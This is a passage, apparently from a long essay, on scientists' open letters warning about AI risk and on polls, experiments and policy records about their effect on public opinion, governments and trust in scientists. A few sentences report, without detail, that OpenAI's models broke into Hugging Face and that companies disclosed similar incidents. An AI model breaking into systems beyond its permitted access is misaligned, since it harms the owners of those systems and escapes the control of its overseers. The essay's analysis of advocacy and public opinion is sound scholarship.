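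In the extinction statement, scientists warned of a danger. Under the superintelligence statement, they would also decide, together with the public, when the ban could end. Since AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, the "broad scientific consensus" the statement requires could take decades. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell nevertheless said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Max Tegmark said in the same release that "experts want to ban it". Some experts do, but in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, slightly more researchers were optimistic about faster AI progress than about slower progress.

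Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the signatories had avoided the hard problem of enforcement. Enforcing such a ban worldwide would take a global organisation with enormous power, and he thought few people would enjoy signing a text that said so. Tegmark replied that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His analogy supports agreeing on a goal first, but it doesn't help much with enforcement, because a country that tolerates child labour does not endanger every other country by doing so.

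In January 2026 about 90 political and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel to work on the Pro-Human declaration. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that they did not know who else was invited until they entered the room. The resulting principles include the ban on superintelligence but also cover children's emotional attachment to chatbots, criminal penalties for executives and the protection of family bonds. A machine learning professor has no special authority on most of these subjects.

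The coalition's strength comes from supporters such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Politicians can estimate how many voters such groups reach without having to trust a scientist's word. Hardin reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) that the institute was also running an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million. In Bourdieu's terms, the signatories were relying much less on scientific capital and much more on ordinary political strength.

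This breadth won over some critics. Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, endorsed the declaration. So did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who had criticised the attention given to extinction in 2023. The Project Liberty Institute attached a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

The drafters of the October letter relied on scientific authority again. They wrote it after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and other companies had disclosed similar incidents. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Many signatories come from security, including the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford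 and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon. Their field has spent decades on sandboxing, or running a program where it can't affect anything outside. The security researchers could therefore vouch for the letter's main request from their own work, which nobody could do for the extinction statement.

### The opposing statements

In July 2023 the British Computer Society, the UK's professional body for computing, published an open letter that called AI a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people from business, universities and public bodies signed it. They also wanted professional standards and well-funded regulation, so they disagreed with the extinction statement mostly about how dangerous AI is.

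On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on safety and openness. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, were among those who signed it. The signatories accepted that people could abuse openly available models, but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness "a global priority", a phrase the Center for AI Safety had used five months earlier about the risk of extinction.

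Companies revived the argument in 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denying that it had ever wanted open-weight models banned.

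OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and also endorsed Pacing the Frontier, which appeared four days after the letter. The two are compatible, since someone can want open models today and a way to slow automated research later. In August, more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, according to DW. An American official who followed the subject would have received at least four open letters on AI between late July and mid-October.

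Only the British Computer Society's letter directly contradicts the extinction statement. Mozilla's signatories and the 235 companies disagreed with some of the proposed remedies, and the companies had products to defend. But a reader who knows only that experts have signed letters on both sides will probably think the experts disagree about the danger.

### LeCun's missing signature

Journalists notice when Hinton and Bengio sign a statement and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, doesn't. Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) that LeCun had not signed the October letter and had argued that the recent incidents mainly reflected engineering failures, not existential risks from AI.

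The drafters had allowed for much of this view. In their first paragraph they wrote that one could see the incidents as evidence for the importance of alignment, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and that both problems needed work. Their most urgent recommendation was an engineering measure, to disconnect dangerous models from the internet by default. LeCun may have objected to the proposed international body, or to the suggestion that misaligned goals had played a part. Either disagreement would be narrower than a headline about three divided laureates implies.

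A missing signature is also weak evidence of disagreement. Most computer scientists did not sign the October letter. Some never saw it, and others presumably agreed with it but dislike open letters.

### What a repeated signature adds

A signature is informative if the person might have withheld it. Suppose a reader thinks Bengio would sign 95% of warnings whose main claim is true and 90% of those whose main claim is false. If the reader first gave the claim a 20% chance of being true, his signature should raise that only to 21%. Suppose the reader also thinks a security researcher who has never signed a warning would sign 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. That researcher's signature should raise the probability from 20% to 43%.

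Bengio's signature can have less effect on later letters even if readers find him as believable as before. They learned what he thought from his first signature, and the later ones mostly repeat it. A new letter he signs is more informative when it contains a specific claim he hasn't made before.

Earlier letters can also affect how people read later ones. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he declined to sign the pause letter but was glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad. In his view, the letter weakened the extinction statement because opponents used it for years "as a club" against anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. This is one participant's impression, but the reaction to the superintelligence statement fits it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser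 on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, although the signatories had not asked anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

Repeated warnings might lose force the way false alarms do. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. But forecasters know within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, while nobody can yet show that a warning about superintelligence was false. The Global Call's deadline is a request to governments, so missing it would not show that a prediction was wrong.

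Repeated letters may even strengthen a signature's effect on the public. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues (2007) gave people opinions attributed to members of a group and asked how widely the group shared them. One member who expressed an opinion three times had about 90% of the effect of three members who each expressed it once. The researchers proposed that people mistake the familiarity of a repeated opinion for popularity. If open letters work similarly, Bengio's sixth signature makes the public think more experts agree with him, although it adds no new expert.

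### A thousand names from one circle

People who train in the same laboratories and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and this limits what their combined judgement is worth. Suppose that n people each estimate the chance of a catastrophe, that their errors are equally large on average, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical). Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

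n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between signatories, a thousand of them count as about 9.9 independent ones. The 420 signatories of the October letter would count as 9.8, and a list of any length could not count as more than 10. After the first few dozen names from one circle, further names from it add almost nothing.

Signatories also influence each other. Hinton's early signature on the extinction statement made it easier for others to sign but also made their judgements less independent. At least 15 of the Pro-Human declaration's individual endorsers work for the Future of Life Institute, including the author of its press release. Nearly 70 of the October signatories, about one in six, are Canadian, which suggests that the drafters' contacts shaped the list.

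The formula concerns errors that people in a circle share, such as an assumption none of them has thought to question. Agreement alone isn't a fault. Climate scientists, for example, agree largely because they have all seen the same good measurements.

Organisers can do better by recruiting signatories from a different group than by adding more from the same one. Bannon and Rice probably make few of the same mistakes, but neither has studied AI, so their joint support shows mainly that people in both parties are worried. The security researchers in October were more useful because they knew the subject and had come to it from a different field.

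### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began collecting signatures against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Signatories declared there was no convincing scientific evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic heating. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote a covering letter, and the organisers enclosed an article laid out like one from the academy's journal. The academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

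The Oregon Petition eventually gathered 31,487 names by its organisers' count, almost the same number as the pause letter. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, and the organisers' own breakdown listed only 39 climatologists. In 2001 Scientific American took a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of those was an active climate researcher. Six would no longer sign, three did not remember the petition, one had died and five did not answer.

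The petition probably did little to keep the United States out of Kyoto, because the Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining such a treaty. Its effect on public beliefs is easier to measure. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,000 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People who read that 97% agree raised their estimates by about 20 points, while people who saw the petition's website lowered theirs by about 9. Among those who saw both, the two effects cancelled out.

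Warning readers about the petition beforehand restored much of the effect. When the researchers explained that some of the names were fake and that fewer than 1% of signatories had a background in climate science, estimates still rose by about 13 points. Readers can evidently use information about who signed if someone gives it to them.

AI researchers who warn of extinction are in a weaker position than climate scientists. The petition's organisers were hiding a consensus on climate change that others had measured, but no survey has found a comparable consensus on AI. The British Computer Society's signatories may therefore represent the field's views about as well as the Center for AI Safety's do.

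### Great Barrington and John Snow

Two groups of scientists who signed rival statements during the Covid-19 pandemic were more evenly matched. On 4 October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed the Great Barrington Declaration at a free-market research institute in Massachusetts. They proposed that people at low risk should live normally and build up immunity while society protected the vulnerable. Ten days later the John Snow Memorandum, a reply by other researchers in The Lancet, called herd immunity through infection a dangerous fallacy without scientific support.

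The declaration gathered more than 900,000 signatures, mostly from the public, and journalists found the fake name "Dr Johnny Bananas" among its listed medical supporters. The memorandum collected about 6,900 signatures from scientists and health professionals. Neither total shows what most epidemiologists thought.

In BMJ Open, John Ioannidis (2022), also of Stanford, compared the leading signatories of the two statements. By his measure, 21 of the declaration's 47 and 15 of the memorandum's 34 were among the most cited scientists in their fields, nearly the same proportion. But all 34 of the memorandum's leading signatories had personal Twitter accounts, compared with 19 of the declaration's 47. He suggested that this visibility might have made the memorandum look like the dominant view.

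Ioannidis was hardly neutral, since he had criticised lockdowns and done research with Bhattacharya. The signatories he studied came from 30 fields, and a much-cited chemist may know little about epidemics. But his numbers show that either list can have famous scientists at the top, so readers can't tell from those names which side the relevant experts support.

Rival signatures did not keep the declaration's authors away from officials. They met the US health secretary the day after signing. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), privately asked colleagues for a "quick and devastating published take down". Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025. Trump's return to office explains the appointment more than the declaration does, but condemnation by thousands of scientists clearly did not disqualify Bhattacharya.

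### How people interpret a disagreement

Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which most experts agreed from those on which experts were evenly divided, even though they had seen the same counts. A televised debate between Hinton and LeCun could therefore make the field look evenly split even if the presenter read out survey results first.

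In a survey experiment with Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest scientific dissent lowered support for environmental policy. Opponents of a policy can therefore reduce support for it by keeping scientific disagreement visible, even if they don't win the argument.

People also judge how much experts disagree and why. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists, astrophysicists, and students and graduates without relevant expertise. The non-experts rated disagreement among climate scientists at 1.6 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the climate scientists rated it at 1.2. The gap was wider for the importance of financial incentives in causing the disagreement, which non-experts rated at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and climate scientists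 at 2.1.

However, the non-experts were neutral, on average, about whether persistent disagreement meant that scientists' methods were unreliable, and they tended to reject the idea that there was no correct theory. Astrophysicists studying cosmic rays reported more disagreement in their own field than climate scientists did in theirs, but thought money and ideology played little part in it. People seem to be more suspicious of disagreement when someone stands to profit from the answer.

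Beebe and colleagues ran a survey, so they can't show that seeing a dispute caused these suspicions, and their non-experts came from only two universities. But if AI disputes work the same way, readers will have reasons to suspect both sides. Altman signed the extinction statement as the head of OpenAI, and LeCun signed Mozilla's defence of openness while working for Meta, which was giving away its models.

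## Did the warnings change public opinion or government policy?

Even readers who distrust both sides of a dispute may notice the danger being argued about. More people may then come to believe in the danger, and governments may act on it, but the evidence for each of these effects is different. The 2023 warnings got a great deal of attention for a short time. Polls found broad sympathy with them but little sign that they had changed what people believed. The warnings helped put extinction on several governments' agendas, most visibly Britain's, although the decisions that followed also had other causes. The evidence on attention and belief concerns the field's credibility with the public, while the policy record concerns its credibility with officials.

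### News and searches

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares how 18 large news sites in the United States, Britain and India covered AI in the six months before that date and the six months after. Together, the sites published an average of 132 articles about AI a month before the release and 842 a month after it. In sentences about AI, the share of language built on the verb "to warn" roughly tripled. Two researchers read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period, and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

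The later period includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, but also the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers don't claim to know what caused the change. Much of the change came from stories about fraud and other abuses of the new tools. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sample. Cristianini criticised the extinction statement for causing this kind of generic alarm, but it came out too late in May to explain the increase.

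Extinction remained a small part of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential threats make up at most 9% of the coverage of AI risks in any region. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased much more during 2023 than articles about long-term ones. The open letters also had to compete with a lot of other AI news. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 24,827 articles published up to November 2023 and found that coverage jumped when companies announced new systems and when politicians debated policy.

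Search data give a clearer sign of the extinction statement's effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) uses Google Trends, which measures a search's popularity relative to its own peak or to other searches. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center published the statement. They rose from a very low level, though, and the Bletchley summit that November hardly affected them. A smaller peak in "AI extinction" searches in August 2025 coincided with a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide", after news reports about the death of a Californian teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero on the same scale until those reports appeared.

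The timing of the May peak makes it good evidence that the statement reached the public. It is weaker evidence of how many people the statement reached, because someone who saw it on television might have searched for Hinton's name or not searched at all.

### What the first polls asked

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but didn't mention anyone who disagreed. Eleven days later, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked a more neutral version of the question for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly gave the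 opposing view of others.

Rethink Priorities tested the extinction statement separately on 2 and 3 June by showing people the exact sentence. In July, YouGov put the same sentence to American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution.

| Poll | Text tested | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023, 20,810 adults | A pause, with the letter's argument | 69% | 13% |
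| Elsey and Moss, 14 April 2023, 2,444 adults | A pause, with both sides mentioned | 51% | 25% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023, 2,407 adults | The extinction statement, word for word | 59% agreed | 26% disagreed |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023, 1,001 voters | The extinction statement, word for word | 70% agreed | Not reported here |

The signatories may not explain the 18-point gap between the first two polls. The pollsters recruited people differently, and another YouGov poll that included a counterargument still found 60% in favour of a pause. AI Impacts also warns that some of the organisations behind the 2023 polls, including Rethink Priorities, may have agendas. In all of the polls, far more Americans supported a pause than opposed one.

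Many of these people had probably not thought about the matter before. When Elsey and Moss asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Seven weeks later, a clear majority agreed that AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Like Schneier, they could support the statement without expecting AI to kill everyone. In June, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1%. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the median to 15% and the average to 26%.

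Not everyone who disagreed with the sentence rejected the risk. In the third study summarised in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, often citing climate change. Only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

### Did people become more worried?

Rethink Priorities asked Americans the same question in April and June, before and after the extinction statement, the year's most famous AI warning. This gives better evidence of the statement's effect than a single poll taken afterward. An estimated 71% of American adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives in April, compared with 68% in June. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would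 mean no difference. The statement evidently didn't make Americans anxious about AI, though the question covered every kind of harm and could have missed a change in beliefs about extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, found a bigger change over a longer period. Its researchers asked Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. About 6.9% included AI in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023. The pause letter appeared between the two surveys, but so did most of the early publicity about ChatGPT, which the researchers thought was the more likely cause. The April figure represents only about 43 of 350 people.

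Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed later polls and found that about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI in both 2023 and 2025. Concern also outweighed excitement in the American surveys reviewed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, though many people felt both equally. But in June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, one of the organisations behind Trippenbach's paper, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A politician who reads both results will conclude that voters dislike the risk but probably won't choose a candidate because of it.

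Public concern about the pace of AI development may have grown since 2023, when about 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a survey described by Humanist Perspectives. In October 2026, AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The change could be small, because "most" might mean just over half and the two surveys may have worded the question differently. There is also no way to tell how much of any change came from scientists' letters, since new models, lost jobs and security incidents during those three years could have affected opinion too.

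### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the 2023 warnings thought they did harm by distracting people from discrimination, fraud and other damage that AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

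The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

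Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, given that participants read five headlines in a row. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

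One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, partly to check such results, and found no drop. The findings therefore count against the distraction hypothesis, at least as a claim about what individuals think just after reading the news.

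Critics can reply that they were mainly worried about institutions. People can rate two dangers as serious without giving up anything, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence on institutions is mixed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities, and the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, a new $1.1 million grant in August 2023. But the Bletchley summit concentrated on the most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues later cited the summit's priorities when they dropped bias and copyright from their report.

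### Which messages move people?

People who believe a warning may not act on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages.

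Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last among most groups of respondents, and it ranked only fourth among people aged 18 to 24, the group most receptive to it. For jobs and children, messages that described the risk also did better than messages that appealed to a consensus, which suggests that a list of eminent names may not be a good way to mobilise voters.

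However, the method measures only the relative strength of the messages. Even if all 18 would get people to sign a petition, one theme would still rank last. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out how to build a movement for AI regulation, but they asked participants what they would do and didn't check whether participants did it.

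Longer explanations seem to have more effect. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed people one of seven news items and questioned them before and after. Some watched Stuart Russell explain on CNN why AI experiments should pause, and others watched Gary Marcus argue on CNBC for the six-month pause. In both groups, 48% of viewers showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction afterwards, and their average estimate of its probability rose by 9 percentage points. Two items from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted, raised awareness in about 30% of viewers. But each item had only 50 viewers, and there was no control group. People who have just watched a professor talk about AI and extinction are also likely to mention AI when asked about extinction.

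The survey at Harvard in March 2026 has the same problem. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

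Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The arguments may persuade people only until they hear the replies, or the experts may have already taken the arguments into account. A sample of ten experts is too small to tell which.

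The survey also asked about the extinction statement, and 93% of the audience agreed with it before Soares spoke. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates had agreed in a 2024 survey. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on this book, so it was a poor test of whether scientists can persuade the public, and Soares was one of the two people who analysed the results. The survey does show that an hour of argument can shift the views of some interested people who are new to the subject, at least while they are still in the room.

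### Famous names and a real break-in

The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in 2026 to find out which messages about AI risk worked with conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, each with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. As they listened to a script, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part.

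The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real, including to conservatives.

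Small focus groups run by a consultancy can prove very little of this. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their dial scores. Focus groups usually have about ten people, so each round may have had around 40. If 20 of 40 people had found one script convincing and 28 of 40 the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. Engagious also changed several things at once. For the August script, it added an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it is dehumanising. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. The August groups also met after the full story of the break-in had come out, though most participants had missed it.

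The idea is still plausible, and someone could test it properly by randomly giving a few thousand people one script or the other. A third script should quote scientists without company jobs, because Engagious tested only statements by executives, and conservatives' reaction to Altman doesn't show how they would react to Bengio.

Participants' views on policy depended less on worry about catastrophe than the scriptwriters had expected. In July they supported all six proposed measures, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of specific rules. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for such rules without first convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

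### Britain's summit and other decisions of 2023

Like Aguirre, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists government decisions that followed the 2023 letters. It adds the new safety institutes to the list, but cautions that concern doesn't necessarily turn into policy. The timing is weak evidence that the letters caused these decisions, since the decisions also followed the release of ChatGPT.

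The link between the warnings and government policy is best documented for Britain. Soon after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June his office announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, and mentioned the experts' warning from the previous week in the press release.

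Sunak was already moving in this direction. In April he had announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. On 24 May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account included existential threats among the risks they discussed. All three signed the extinction statement, so it's hard to separate the influence of their signatures from that of their visit. A summit also suited a government that wanted a leading role in technology after Brexit. The statement probably did more to make extreme risks the subject of the summit, and to make the announcement look timely, than to persuade Sunak that he needed an AI policy.

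In Washington, the timing is weaker evidence that the warnings changed policy. At the end of March, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed when a reporter asked about a prediction that AI would kill everyone. By 23 May, the administration had published a research plan that mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence. That change came a week before the extinction statement, so the statement could not have caused it. The pause letter came early enough to have contributed, though officials usually need months to write such a plan.

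Scientists' warnings were one of several influences on Biden's executive order of October 2023, and not necessarily the most vivid. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave him plenty more to worry about.

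Officials used the extinction statement in their own arguments. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of extinction had reached Downing Street, the White House and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in Parliament that September and proposed a global panel on AI like the IPCC. The summit, held two months later, led to Bengio's report. Von der Leyen's speech is good evidence that she found the statement useful, but she may already have wanted such a panel.

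Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute that Britain set up in November 2023 still tests leading companies' models, now as the AI Security Institute. Officials can keep testing models after the publicity has faded, and this work is probably the most durable policy result that can be partly credited to the 2023 warnings.

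### The answers of 2026

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Three weeks later he created a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).

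Trump's tone changed more than his policy. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Scientists issued several warnings during those two months, including the October letter on cybersecurity. But the country also faced a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks and held midterm elections, and no published record connects the president's change of tone to any letter.

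The connection is clearer in Congress. Reuters credited the public warnings by Coxon and Hubinger with prompting some members to call for new rules. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none had become law.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went furthest towards what the scientists wanted. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, he had already told reporters that the world must take the scientists' warnings seriously, and had welcomed the idea of an international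 AI agency. He can't compel governments to agree, and his new deadline falls four and a half years after the extinction statement.

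## Does speaking out make people trust scientists less?

In experiments, most of them about climate scientists, scientists who argued for a policy usually lost little or no public trust. They lost more if they were arrested at a protest, and those who took a political party's side lost trust among its opponents. Surveys find that Americans trust AI scientists much less than scientists in general, but these surveys can't show whether scientists' warnings about AI are a cause. Nearly all of this evidence concerns credibility with the public, and there is much less on credibility with fellow researchers.

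The experiments cover advocacy and activism. Advocacy means arguing for a policy through ordinary channels, such as an opinion piece or an open letter. Activism means direct public action, such as a march or a blockade. Signing the pause letter was advocacy, while Pause AI's protest outside Microsoft's office was activism.

### Asking for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six statements by an invented meteorologist, Dr David Wilson. The mildest only reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million, while the strongest recommended specific measures. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported before the study was published that Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. It did not fall when he called for limits on emissions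 from coal plants, so recommending a policy can't by itself have caused the loss. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not fall either. But the researchers had made Wilson a meteorologist because people generally trust weather forecasters, an advantage that AI scientists don't have.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether controversy was the problem. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 American adults a short extract from an opinion piece by a Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some participants read only about the dangers. Others also read a mild proposal or a more contested one. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the contested one was to require everyone to get a yearly flu shot.

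Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with describing the dangers alone. No other proposal significantly lowered it. Proposing severe weather alerts, limits on building near the coast, or tax rebates for solar panels raised it by 0.26 to 0.29 points.

Controversy doesn't explain this pattern well. Participants found the contested climate proposal almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots, but it didn't hurt Wilson's credibility. Beall and colleagues suggest the difference is that a vaccine mandate affects everyone's body, whereas few people own land by the sea. If that is right, AI scientists who want to restrict a few companies' largest training runs risk less credibility than those who want to take chatbots away from users.

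Readers found Wilson more credible if they thought he wanted to serve the public, and less credible if they thought he wanted to promote himself. Those who thought he wanted to persuade them did not find him less credible, and when the topic was flu or climate change, they found him more credible. The researchers could not randomly assign these beliefs, and people who already liked Wilson may have assumed his motives were good. Still, believing that a scientist wants to serve the public seems to support the scientist's credibility, so critics who call AI warnings a form of marketing could damage it more than the warnings do.

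People may also mind advocacy less when they expect it. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, whose work Beall and colleagues discuss, found that a persuasive message raised trust in climate scientists among readers who had been led to believe that such scientists usually try to persuade, but lowered it among readers who expected only information. This supports Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy. Post and Bienzeisler (2024) also provide some support for his idea of the honest broker. Their work suggests that scientists can gain trust by presenting policies as options rather than imperatives.

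### Admitting what one values

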